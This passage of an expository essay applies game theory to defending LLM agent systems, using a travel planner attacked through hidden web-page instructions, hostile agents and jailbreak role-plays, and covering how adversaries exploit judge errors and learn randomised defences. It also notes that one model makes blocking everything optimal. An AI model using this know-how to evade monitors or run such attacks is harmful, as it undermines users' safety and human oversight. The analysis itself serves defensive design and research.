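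The third step of the proof above holds when the game is zero-sum, because the attacker then wants to send any prompt that hurts the defender. With swapped rewards, this no longer follows. For example, some web page might make the travel planner produce gibberish and ruin a booking. A saboteur would look for such a page, but the attacker would have no reason to. All equilibria of a zero-sum game also give the designer the same payoff, while a general-sum game can have equilibria that are better or worse for the designer.

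In theory, the disagreement may matter less than it seems. Paulus and colleagues analyse an idealised defender that can choose its reply to each prompt separately. Its best policy is to give the best reply to every prompt, however often that prompt arrives, so the policy doesn't depend on the attacker. Changing the attacker's payoff changes only which prompts the defender trains on.

This analysis assumes the defender can base its reply on whether the original request was harmful, but the real defender can't see that. If the same wording can come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the defender has to guess. With rewards of 0 and 1, it should deflect when more than half of the requests behind that wording are harmful, and this share does depend on the attacker. Requiring a rewritten request to keep its original meaning makes such wording less common, but some requests are ambiguous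 however faithfully the attacker rewrites them.

A designer can train against one attacker and test against another. Training against the swapped attacker would avoid the easy trick, and testing against an attacker rewarded for any failure, including gibberish, would still show whether a saboteur could use that trick.

### MaMa's game is zero-sum in effect

The game that Nöther and colleagues define is equivalent to a zero-sum game, although it looks general-sum because the designer cares about quality and safety while the adversary cares only about safety. The equivalence follows from their definitions, but they do not show it in their paper and leave zero-sum versions to future work.

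Let $Q(d)$ be the expected quality of the system $d$ when nobody attacks it, and let $S(d')$ be the expected safety of $d'$, the system as it runs under attack. The designer's payoff is $Q(d) + \eta S(d')$. The adversary sees $d$ and chooses the $d'$ within its budget that minimizes $S(d')$.

Now suppose the adversary tried to minimise the designer's whole payoff instead. By the time it chooses, $d$ is fixed, so $Q(d)$ is the same number for every attack. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change which option is lowest, and neither does multiplying by a positive $\eta$:

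$$\min_{d'} \big[\,Q(d) + \eta S(d')\,\big] \;=\; Q(d) + \eta \min_{d'} S(d')$$

The two adversaries therefore have exactly the same best responses to every design. The designer faces the same problem against either of them, which is to find

$$\max_{d}\ \min_{d'}\ \big[\,Q(d) + \eta S(d')\,\big].$$

This is the maximin problem of a zero-sum game. More generally, if we add to one player's payoff a term that only the other player controls, the first player's best responses stay the same.

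An exact solution would therefore carry the usual maximin guarantee, which holds whether the adversary wants to steal or to sabotage. In practice, a search only approximates that solution, so the guarantee is no stronger than the attacks the search found.

The equivalence depends on measuring quality without an attack. Suppose a planner scores 4 for quality in ordinary use, and the adversary can choose between two attacks with these invented scores:

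| Attack | Safety under attack | Quality under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the card number and complete the trip | 2 | 4 |
| Cancel the bookings | 3 | 1 |

An adversary that minimises safety steals the card number. With $\eta = 1$, an adversary that minimises ordinary quality plus safety does the same, since the total is $4 + 2$ for the theft and $4 + 3$ for cancelling the bookings. But if the designer's payoff counts the quality of the attacked trip, the totals are 6 for the theft and 4 for the cancellation, so an adversary that minimises the designer's payoff cancels the bookings. A designer who has tested only against attacks on safety may never have seen the cancellation attack.

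Nöther and colleagues found that their improved systems generally did better work under attack than the original systems did, although still worse than without an attack. This is encouraging, but their adversary wasn't trying to lower the quality of the work. To protect against one that is, the designer would have to include the quality of work under attack in the objective and search for attacks that lower it.

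The equivalence also fails when the adversary has costs of its own, like the spammer who pays for each alteration to an email. Suppose the theft costs the adversary 3 and the cancellation costs 1, in the same units as safety. An adversary that minimises safety plus its own cost compares $2 + 3 = 5$ for the theft with $3 + 1 = 4$ for the cancellation, so it cancels the bookings. The guarantee on ordinary quality and safety still holds, but the designer may make sacrifices to block a theft that nobody would attempt. The zero-sum version also assigns no value to a defence that makes an attack more expensive without making it less harmful, though in practice this may be the cheapest protection.

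### When the judge is wrong

All these payoffs depend on a judge, usually another language model, and the guarantees cover only the scores it gives. If the reward model in the safety theorem scores a harmful reply as safe, the theorem does not rule out that reply.

If the judge's score differs from the true payoff by at most $\delta$ for every design and every attack, then choosing the design with the best worst-case score lowers the designer's true worst-case payoff by at most $2\delta$ compared with the best possible choice. The chosen design's true worst-case payoff is at most $\delta$ below its worst-case score. That score is at least as high as the worst-case score of the design with the best true worst-case payoff, which is at most $\delta$ below that payoff.

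But $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere, and testers usually measure typical errors. Nöther and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 50 randomly chosen runs. Agreement was 0.88 for safety and 0.80 for quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. This is good agreement, but about 60% of samples of that size would miss a kind of error that affects 1% of runs, and an adversary could still find that error and exploit it every time.

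Both players also unintentionally select for the judge's errors. The adversary keeps the attacks with the lowest scores, which will include some that the judge scored too low. The designer keeps the system with the highest score, which is more likely than the others to have been scored too high. In an agent system, the judge may also read text that a hostile agent wrote, so an adversary can try to mislead the judge directly.

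Paulus and colleagues saw what looks like this effect in training. Their usual judge compares two replies and picks the better one. They model the chance that reply $y$ beats reply $y'$ as

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big),$$

where $R$ is an unseen reward and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so a judge that is equally generous to both replies does no harm. When they switched to a judge that scored each reply separately, the rewards recorded in training looked better, but the defender got worse. Harmful answers rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 8.5% to 30.8% on another set.

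They conclude that separate scores are easier to exploit. They suspect the same of a smaller judge model, which also gave higher rewards. They don't claim that comparisons are always better. With a different training algorithm, comparisons again improved safety but noticeably reduced usefulness.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their defender had only learned to exploit quirks of WildGuard, the classifier used to train it. They trained another model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. It did better than the original on 8 of 11 safety measures, which would be surprising if the original's gains came from quirks of WildGuard. Separate judges also found fewer successful attacks after training. These checks are useful, but they can't detect mistakes that all the judges share. In the standard safety tests, the classifier received only the first 512 tokens of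 each answer, so no classifier could have detected harm that came later.

Some harms don't need a judge, because an ordinary program can check whether money left the account or a message went to an unknown address. Nöther and colleagues used such rules in a separate test where the adversary had to cause a specified action. Rules cover only the harms somebody thought to list, so a designer will still need a judge for the rest. Human checking is most valuable on the lowest-scoring attacks and the winning design, since these are the results the search is most likely to have selected because the judge made a mistake.

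## Choosing the solution concept

After settling the moves and payoffs, a designer still has to choose a solution concept, a rule for which strategies count as solutions. Different concepts can lead to different designs for the same payoffs.

Suppose the travel planner can do only a limited amount of checking on each run. Design D1 mostly checks web pages, D2 mostly checks messages between agents, and D3 divides its checking evenly, which leaves both checks weak. Attack A1 hides instructions in a web page, and attack A2 works through a hostile agent. The game is zero-sum, and the designer's payoff is the probability (invented for this example) that the planner withstands the attack.

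| Design | A1 | A2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| D3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

### The best guarantee

Maximin is the concept for a designer who asks how much they can be sure of, whatever the adversary does. Let $p$ be a mixed strategy for the designer, and let $u(p,a)$ be the designer's expected payoff against attack $a$. A maximin strategy is any $p$ that attains

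$$\max_{p}\ \min_{a \in A}\ u(p,a).$$

A designer who must pick a single design picks D3, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.45 of withstanding the attack. Using D1 half the time and D2 the other half does better. This mixture withstands A1 with probability $(0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6$ and A2 with probability $(0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6$.

No mixture of designs guarantees more than 0.6. Suppose the adversary uses A1 40% of the time and A2 60% of the time. D1 then averages $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, D2 averages $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, and D3 averages 0.45. Since no single design averages more than 0.6 against this adversary, no mixture can either. The value of the game is therefore 0.6.

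D3 is the best single design, but the best mixture uses only the other two. A designer who ranked the three by their worst case and kept only the winner could not build that mixture.

The exploitability of a fixed strategy is the value of the game minus the strategy's payoff against a best response. It is 0.2 for D1, 0.3 for D2, 0.15 for D3, and zero for the equal mixture.

### Keeping the draw hidden

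The guarantee of 0.6 holds only if the adversary cannot see the draw. An adversary who sees it will use A2 against D1 and A1 against D2. The mixture then withstands only $(0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35$ of attacks on average, which is worse than D3.

Suppose the adversary sees the draw in a share $s$ of runs and learns nothing about it in the rest. The mixture then guarantees $0.6 - 0.25s$, which is more than D3's 0.45 when $s$ is below 60%. The designer can therefore tolerate some leakage in this example, but has to check whether response times or error messages reveal the draw.

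The choice also depends on when the adversary acts. An adversary who plants text on a web page usually writes it before the planner draws a design for that run. A user in a long conversation can watch how the planner behaves and adapt, so a draw made once at the start may not stay hidden for long.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014), which covers patrols and inspections, also stresses the difference between committing to a distribution over patrols and picking a patrol at random, then committing to it where the attacker can see. The paper discusses ARMOR, a system that helped police at Los Angeles International Airport randomise their road checkpoints and dog patrols.

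Even a hidden draw gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If the planner draws again for each of five independent attacks, it withstands all five with probability $0.6^5$, or about 0.08, so the adversary succeeds at least once with probability of about 0.92. To withstand all five with probability 0.6, the planner would have to withstand each one with probability of about 0.9.

Keeping one draw for all five attempts would be slightly worse. The adversary could use A1 twice and A2 three times, and would succeed at least once with probability 0.95, assuming the attempts are independent once the design is fixed. With D3 the probability is 0.98. Randomising helps in all these cases, but limiting the number of attempts would help more.

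### Nash equilibrium and the minimax theorem

A Nash equilibrium describes a stable pair of choices when neither player sees the other's before choosing. For a designer, it answers the question of whether they would want to change the design after learning the adversary's strategy, and whether the adversary would want to change its attack after learning theirs. Let $q$ be a mixed strategy for the adversary and $w$ the adversary's payoff. The pair $(p^*, q^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

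$$u(p^*,q^*) \ge u(p,q^*) \ \text{ for every } p, \qquad w(p^*,q^*) \ge w(p^*,q) \ \text{ for every } q.$$

The three-design game has no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice. The designer prefers D1 against A1, but the adversary prefers A2 against D1. The designer then prefers D2 against A2, and the adversary prefers A1 against D2, which restarts the cycle. If both players can randomize, the game has an equilibrium in which the designer uses D1 and D2 with equal probability and the adversary uses A1 40% of the time.

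In any zero-sum game, moving second is at least as good as moving first. For single choices this means

$$\max_{d}\min_{a} u(d,a) \ \le\ \min_{a}\max_{d} u(d,a).$$

The designer chooses first on the left side, and the adversary chooses first on the right. In the example, the left side is 0.45. The right side is 0.8, because the designer can answer A1 with D1 for 0.9 and A2 with D2 for 0.8, and the adversary picks the lower of these. Moving second is therefore worth 0.35 to either player.

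Von Neumann's minimax theorem closes this gap. If each player has finitely many moves and may randomise, then

$$\max_{p}\min_{q} u(p,q) \ =\ \min_{q}\max_{p} u(p,q).$$

Both sides equal 0.6 in the example, so neither player loses anything by announcing its odds first. The designer can announce the equal mixture because both attacks do equally well against it. The adversary can announce the 40–60 mixture because D1 and D2 do equally well against it and D3 does worse.

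Maurice Sion extended the theorem in 1958, in *On General Minimax Theorems*, to many games with infinitely many moves. The designer chooses $x$ from a set $X$ and the adversary chooses $y$ from a set $Y$. Both sets must be convex, which means that they contain every blend of their members, and at least one must be compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded. Then

$$\sup_{x}\inf_{y} f(x,y) \ =\ \inf_{y}\sup_{x} f(x,y),$$

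provided that the payoff $f$ is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in $x$, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in $y$. The symbols sup and inf stand for a maximum and a minimum that the players may only be able to approach. Quasi-concavity means that a blend of two designs never does worse than the worse of the two. Quasi-convexity means that a blend of two attacks never leaves the designer better off than the milder of the two. The semicontinuity conditions rule out certain sudden jumps in the payoff.

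For language models, whether these conditions hold depends on what "blend" means. If the designer keeps two models and draws one at random for each run, the payoff is the average of the two payoffs, and the quasi-concavity condition holds. But if the designer averages the weights of the two models, the resulting model may perform worse than both, which would violate the condition. The theorem therefore covers a designer who randomises between models but not, in general, one who adjusts the weights of a single model.

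### What commitment is worth

Designers usually do move first. They release a product, and attackers study it. When the game is not zero-sum, this can be an advantage.

The Stackelberg equilibrium tells a designer what to commit to if the adversary will see the commitment and then pursue its own aims. Let $BR(p)$ be the set of attacks that give the adversary its highest payoff $w$ against the mixed strategy $p$. If this set contains several attacks, the adversary is indifferent between them and the definition has to specify which one it uses. With ties broken for the designer and against the designer respectively, the designer's payoffs are

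$$\max_{p}\ \max_{a \in BR(p)} u(p,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_{p}\ \min_{a \in BR(p)} u(p,a).$$

Korzhyk and colleagues use the first version, which they call strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* calls the two versions optimistic and pessimistic.

An example by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm shows what commitment can achieve. The payoffs in their example also fit a story about the travel planner, in which the designer decides whether to trace suspicious users and the adversary decides whether to steal card numbers or just copy hotel prices. Each cell gives the designer's payoff, then the adversary's.

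| | Steal card numbers | Copy hotel prices |
|---|---|---|
| No tracing | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Tracing | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Tracing lowers the designer's payoff by 1 and doesn't undo a theft, but it makes theft risky enough that the adversary prefers to copy prices. If the two choose without seeing each other's choice, then whatever the adversary does, the designer is better off not tracing. The adversary expects this and steals, so the designer's payoff in the only Nash equilibrium is 2.

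A designer who visibly commits to tracing gets 3, because the adversary copies prices instead of stealing. Committing to trace a random half of all runs makes stealing and copying worth the same to the adversary. If the adversary then copies prices, the designer gets $(4 + 3)/2 = 3.5$.

That figure assumes the adversary breaks the tie in the designer's favor. If the adversary steals instead, the designer gets only 1.5. A careful designer would trace 51% of runs, which makes copying strictly better for the adversary and gives the designer 3.49. Under the pessimistic rule, the designer can get as close to 3.5 as they like but never reach it, which is why the second formula has a supremum instead of a maximum.

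The adversary must also not see which runs the designer traces. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) typically has the follower observe the leader's actual action, not the odds, and breaks ties against the leader. The designer then can't get more than 3, because the adversary would steal in every untraced run. Two papers can therefore both use the term "mixed Stackelberg equilibrium" and give different answers for the same payoffs.

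According to *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. When the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, this holds because the leader could always commit to its Nash strategy. This guarantee does not extend to committing to a single design, which yields 0.45 in the three-design game, compared with 0.6 at the Nash equilibrium.

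### When Stackelberg and Nash agree

A designer may not know whether the adversary will study the system before attacking. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when this matters in security games, where a defender has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker chooses one to attack. Guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum.

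"Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games" proves that the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of that group. Airport checkpoints meet this condition because each covers a single target. Air marshals don't, because they can't skip a flight in the middle of a tour. When the condition holds, the defender can use the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The defender also can't pick a wrong Nash strategy, because in these games any Nash strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy of the other.

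The experiments also covered 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack and guards who had to cover two or three targets together, the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in more than 94% of games, and this share rose to 100% as the defender got more groupings to choose from. With two or three simultaneous attacks, the two strategies differed much more often.

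One of their examples has three targets, one guard, and an attacker who can hit two targets. The attacker always hits the first target. An attack on the second costs the defender 10 if it is unguarded and 9 if it is guarded, so guarding it does little to reduce the loss from an attack. If the attacker can't observe the defence, the defender therefore guards the first target, the attacker hits the first and second, and the defender loses 10. If the attacker can observe it, the defender splits the guard's time equally between the first and second. This makes the second target just unattractive enough that the attacker hits the third instead, and the defender's expected loss falls to 2.

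Attacks on agent systems probably resemble this case more than the one where the two strategies agree. An adversary can plant text in many web pages and write to several agents at once, often with little extra effort. A designer who is unsure whether the adversary can observe the defence should therefore compare the two strategies instead of assuming that they agree. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest doing this by assigning a probability to the adversary observing the defender's odds, then solving the larger game that results.

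Commitment also depends on knowing what the adversary wants. In another of their examples, the defender can guard one of three targets and gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker there, and nothing otherwise. The attacker values all three equally and only wants to avoid the guard. The maximin strategy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees an expected gain of 6/11, or about 0.55. The Stackelberg strategy guards each with probability 1/3, which leaves the attacker indifferent, and yields 1 if the attacker chooses the third target. But it yields only 1/3 if the attacker chooses the first, perhaps because its real aim is to hurt the defender.

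### Who moves first in a conversation

The designer commits to an agent system, meaning a rule for replying to every possible prompt, before the attacker chooses a prompt. The designer therefore moves first, even though the attacker's prompt comes before the model's reply within a conversation.

A rule can look good because nobody tests most of it. Suppose the planner handles every prompt that a sensible attacker would send, but leaks the card number in reply to an odd prompt that this attacker never uses. A Nash equilibrium excludes this only if the attacker would gain by switching to the odd prompt. A designer who wants the planner to respond well at every point, including points that play should never reach, needs a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is everything that can still happen from a given point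 on.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use this concept for training a defending model against an attacking one. Let $\pi_D(\cdot \mid x)$ be the probabilities with which the defender gives each reply to prompt $x$, and let $r_D(x,y)$ be its reward for reply $y$. Their equilibrium has two conditions. The defender gives a best response to every prompt, not just to the ones it expects:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot \mid x) \in \arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot \mid x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

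The attacker then chooses the prompts that maximise its own expected reward against that defender.

Wen and colleagues count a reply as safe if $r_D(x,y) \ge 0$. They assume that for every prompt the defender has some safe fallback, such as a refusal. Their theorem is that, under this assumption, every reply the defender gives with positive probability at a subgame-perfect equilibrium is safe.

The result follows from the first condition. A defender that maximises its expected reward on a prompt uses only replies with the highest available reward, because moving probability from a worse reply to a better one would raise the expected reward. The highest reward is at least that of the fallback, so it is at least 0.

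Self-RedTeam's theorem, by contrast, bounds only the average reward on each prompt when the defender randomises. Wen and colleagues correctly call their own guarantee stronger, but the extra strength comes from assuming that the defender is optimal on every prompt, from which they conclude that it is safe on every prompt. They don't use their second condition in the argument, so the theorem would hold against any attacker, or with no attacker.

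The two methods differ more in their solution concepts than in their order of play. In both, the attacker writes its prompt first in each round, and the defender sees the prompt before replying. Wen and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the interaction as a game with simultaneous moves. Liu and colleagues do analyse Self-RedTeam through a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player chooses its strategy after seeing the other's.

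Training can't easily make the defender optimal on every prompt. Wen and colleagues note that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable, so they train each model in turn while keeping the other fixed. The defender learns from the prompts that the current attacker writes, and its behaviour on other prompts depends on how well that training generalises. After training, one of their models, based on Qwen2.5-7B, still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, down from 70.1%, so it was clearly not at the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

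### Conversations with several turns

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a jailbreak as a conversation of several rounds. After the attacker's opening prompt, each round consists of the defender's reply and then the attacker's next prompt, so Han and Zhu call the defender the leader. Zhu's *LLM-Stackelberg Games* instead treats the user who writes the prompt as the leader and the model as the follower. Prompts and replies alternate in both papers, but the labels differ because the first paper pairs each reply with the next prompt, while the second pairs each prompt with its reply.

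Looking ahead matters in such a conversation. In Han and Zhu's example, an attacker phrases a harmful request as a role-play. The defender can comply, refuse, or redirect the conversation to something safer. Redirecting avoids immediate harm, but it gives the attacker material for a follow-up question that may succeed. The defender therefore works backwards from the possible endings, predicting what the attacker would do after each reply, and picks the reply with the best final result.

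Han and Zhu call the solution a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. Because each player sees every earlier move, this is ordinary subgame-perfect play, with the defender choosing the best reply at each point. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) define a Stackelberg leader in a fuller sense for games with several moves, as a player who publicly announces a whole strategy before the follower responds. This strategy may include replies the leader would prefer not to carry out when the time comes.

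In the tracing example, if the designer decides whether to trace only after the adversary has acted, not tracing is always better by 1, so the adversary steals and the designer gets 2. The designer does better by announcing the policy in advance only if they then keep to it. Software is well suited to keeping such commitments, since a program that suspends an account after a suspicious request will do so even when suspension does more harm than good in that instance. An instruction in a system prompt is a weaker commitment, because the model may not follow it.

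In Han and Zhu's game, the defender loses 1 if the conversation ends in a jailbreak and gets 0 otherwise, so blocking everything is an optimal strategy unless the designer adds a payoff for usefulness.

The full game is also too large to solve, so Han and Zhu replace the equilibrium with a local condition. When the current prompt has failed, the average success rate of prompts close to it in meaning must be at most a small number $\varepsilon$. This is a useful measure of how common weaknesses are near a given prompt, but it doesn't show that there are none. Han and Zhu describe the condition as a limit on the attacker's incentive to deviate, but that incentive depends on the attacker's best alternative rather than the average.

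### When the defender moves last

Liu and colleagues write Self-RedTeam's objective as a minimum over attackers of a maximum over defenders:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

In the literal formulation, the attacker commits first and the defender adapts. A designer needs the opposite order, since the attacker will see the finished system. The two orders give the same value in the idealised game, where the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately and so can prepare all its best replies in advance.

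The order of the minimum and maximum can change the value when the defender can't choose its reply to each attack separately. In the three-design game, the minimum over attacks of the maximum over designs is 0.8. To guarantee this much, a planner would have to behave like D1 against A1 and like D2 against A2. No such design is on the list, perhaps because the planner can't tell which attack it faces or lacks the resources to run both checks. The best single design guarantees 0.45, and the best hidden mixture guarantees 0.6. Training one set of weights raises the same problem, because a change that improves the reply to one prompt may worsen the reply to another.

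A team can also make this mistake when it reports results. Suppose it patches the planner after each wave of attacks and then measures the patched planner against that same wave. It switches to D1 after meeting A1 and reports 0.9, but the adversary then changes its attack and users experience 0.4. The team switches to D2 after meeting A2 and reports 0.8, but the adversary changes its attack again and users experience 0.3. To estimate what a design guarantees, the team has to freeze the design and let the adversary search for a new attack.

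## Designing when the adversary is unknown or imperfect

Most people who attack a travel planner will never find its worst weakness. Some want card numbers, some want a free hotel room, and some paste in a trick from a forum and give up when it fails. A designer who plans for the worst case treats them all as one opponent who knows the whole system and never makes a mistake. Ordinary users then face extra approvals and, as with MaMa's designs, get poorer work on every run. If an opponent that strong never appears, the designer has made the system less useful for no benefit.

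A public system doesn't face a fixed mix of opponents. Anyone can study it, and once a skilled attacker publishes a method that works, unskilled attackers can use it too, so the typical attacker's skill is a poor guide to the attacks the system will face. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that attackers are usually assumed to know the odds with which the defender picks each action because they can watch the defender for a while before acting. It adds that this argument fails if the attacker can't watch first. The assumption is therefore weaker for a planner that only one company's staff can use.

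Both sides have a point, and much depends on what share of the adversaries adapt to the design.

### A prior over types of adversary

A Bayesian Stackelberg game adds uncertainty about who the follower is. The designer faces one of several types of adversary and knows only how likely each type is, while the adversary knows its own type $\theta$ and plays a best response to the designer's strategy $p$. If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of type $\theta$, the designer solves

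$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{\theta} \pi_\theta\, u_\theta\big(p, a_\theta(p)\big), \qquad a_\theta(p) \in \arg\max_{a} w_\theta(p,a),$$

where $u_\theta$ and $w_\theta$ are the designer's and the adversary's payoffs when the adversary is of type $\theta$. *EI-MTD* (2020) uses a game of this kind to defend machine-learning models.

In the three-design game, D1 withstands the web-page attack A1 with probability 0.9 and the hostile-agent attack A2 with probability 0.4. For D2 the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, and for D3 both are 0.45. Suppose that one type of adversary can only plant text (A1) and the other can only take over an agent (A2). If the adversary is the first type with probability $\pi$, D1 withstands the attack with overall probability $0.4 + 0.5\pi$ and D2 with $0.8 - 0.5\pi$. D1 is the better choice when $\pi$ is above 0.4, and D2 when it is below. The better of the two always achieves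 at least 0.6, so D3 is not optimal under any prior, even though it has the best worst case.

Another type of adversary can use either attack and studies the design first, so it chooses the attack that the design withstands least often. If a share $\alpha$ of adversaries are of this type and 40% of the rest are text-planters, D1 withstands an average of $0.6 - 0.2\alpha$ of attacks. D3 does better only when $\alpha$ is above three quarters. The choice is easier for a designer who can pick between D1 and D2 at random and keep the result hidden, because an equal mixture withstands 60% of attacks from every type. However, if no adversary adapts and 70% are text-planters, the mixture still withstands only 60%, while D1 alone would withstand 75%.

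ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport police's scheduling system, used this kind of game from its launch in August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes attacker types that range from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists. The game isn't zero-sum, since even an attacker who gets caught may value the publicity.

Such games are hard to solve. The older method merges all the adversary types into one adversary whose strategy specifies an attack for each type, so four types with eight options each produce $8^4 = 4{,}096$ strategies. ARMOR's algorithm finds each type's best attack separately, which gives the same answer because the types don't affect each other. It solved dog-patrol games with 784 police options and four types in under 80 seconds. The older method could solve them with only two types within a 20-minute limit.

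In ARMOR's model, weighting the odds by the value of the targets greatly improved the score. On one Friday, three dog teams placed with ARMOR's odds scored 1.37, while six teams placed uniformly at random scored −1.47. These scores depend on the model's payoffs being right.

When Pita and colleagues varied the prior probability of one of two adversary types from 0.1 to 0.9, the best odds for placing two checkpoints didn't change. But in the three-design game, the best single design changes at a prior of 0.4, so a designer should test a range of priors before relying on a rough one.

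Evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Before ARMOR, the police alternated their checkpoints, which an observer could learn to predict. Officers later made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled, but Pita and colleagues note that this was not a controlled experiment.

### Adversaries who make mistakes

Every type in a Bayesian Stackelberg game still plays a perfect best response. Quantal response relaxes this by making better attacks more likely without making them certain. Against the strategy $p$, the adversary chooses attack $a$ with probability

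$$\Pr(a \mid p) = \frac{e^{\lambda w(p,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda w(p,a')}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how reliably the adversary finds the better attack. At $\lambda = 0$ the adversary picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows its choice approaches a best response.

Suppose the adversary's payoff in the three-design game is its chance of success. Against D1, A2 succeeds with probability 0.6 and A1 with probability 0.1. The chance that each design withstands an attack is as follows:

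| $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing A2 against D1 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

D3 becomes the best single design only when the adversary picks the better attack more than nine times in ten, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 4.4. The value of $\lambda$ depends on the payoff units, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so an estimate from one game doesn't carry over to another.

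The United States Coast Guard began using a patrol scheduler based on quantal response in Boston in April 2011. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) said they believed it was the first real security system to use the model. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with $\lambda = 0.5$ behaved almost randomly and one with $\lambda = 4$ nearly always chose the same target. The researchers took 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range and planned for $\lambda = 1.5$, which gave the best average result across it.

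The model was a zero-sum game, so the plan for a perfectly rational attacker was the maximin plan. In simulations, the quantal response plan outperformed it across the plausible range, and the gap widened when patrols sometimes failed to follow the schedule. A maximin plan tends to bring several targets to the same lowest payoff, so a departure from the schedule is likely to push one of them lower still. The quantal response plan typically had only one target at its lowest payoff.

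However, the simulated attackers followed quantal response, so these results show what happens when the designer has the wrong $\lambda$, not whether real attackers choose this way. On that question, An and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Rong Yang and others in which quantal response modelled human players of security games better than competing models did. A different model of human error also has support. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which people chose an attack after limited observation of the defence. The defence that did best assumed an anchoring bias, a tendency to lean towards treating all the defender's options as equally likely.

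Before PROTECT, Boston's patrols were concentrated on one day of the week and sparse on another. Under PROTECT, the sparse day disappeared, and crews visited valuable targets more consistently. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity with no additional resources, but they had received better patrol guidance at the same time, so PROTECT may not explain the whole increase. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York adopted the system in early 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach followed.

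These findings probably apply best to people who attack an agent system once or twice. A program that attacks thousands of times and keeps what works may choose badly at first, but its later choices will look more like those of an adversary with a high $\lambda$.

### Minimax regret

A designer may have no basis for either a prior or a value of $\lambda$ and still find the worst case too gloomy. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed looking at regret instead. The regret of a design against an attack is how much better the best design for that attack would have done, and the designer picks the design whose largest regret is smallest:

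$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ \Big[\max_{d'} u(d',a) - u(d,a)\Big].$$

| Design | Regret against A1 | Regret against A2 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Under minimax regret, the designer picks D1. D1 is only 0.05 below D3 in the worst case and 0.45 above it against A1. If the designer can randomise, using D1 60% of the time and D2 40% lowers the largest expected regret to 0.24.

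A drawback of this rule is that adding a design the designer rejects can change which of the others the designer picks. Suppose a fourth design withstands A1 with probability 0.1 and A2 with certainty. Its largest regret is 0.8, so the designer rejects it. But it raises the best available probability of withstanding A2 from 0.8 to 1. D1's largest regret is then 0.6 and D3's is 0.55, so the designer now picks D3.

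Regret also compares designs against the same attack, but an adaptive adversary would change its attack if the design changed. D1's regret of 0.4 against A2 is calculated as if the adversary would still use A2 against D2, although A1 works much better against D2. The rule therefore makes more sense when the designer doesn't know which attacks the adversary can use than when the adversary can use any attack on the list and observes the design.

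### Adversarial risk analysis

Bayesian games usually assume that both sides know the game, including the prior over types. Real attackers and designers rarely share that much. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Rios and David Banks dropped the assumption in adversarial risk analysis, which they proposed in 2009. It treats the adversary's choice as something for the designer to forecast:

1. The designer writes down the adversary's decision as the adversary might see it, with its possible attacks, gains, costs and expected chances of success.
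2. The designer puts probabilities on the numbers they don't know.
3. For each design $d$, the designer draws those numbers at random, works out which attack an adversary with those numbers would choose, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that lead to attack $a$ is the forecast $\Pr(a \mid d)$.
4. The designer picks the design with the highest expected payoff, $\sum_a \Pr(a \mid d)\, u(d,a)$.

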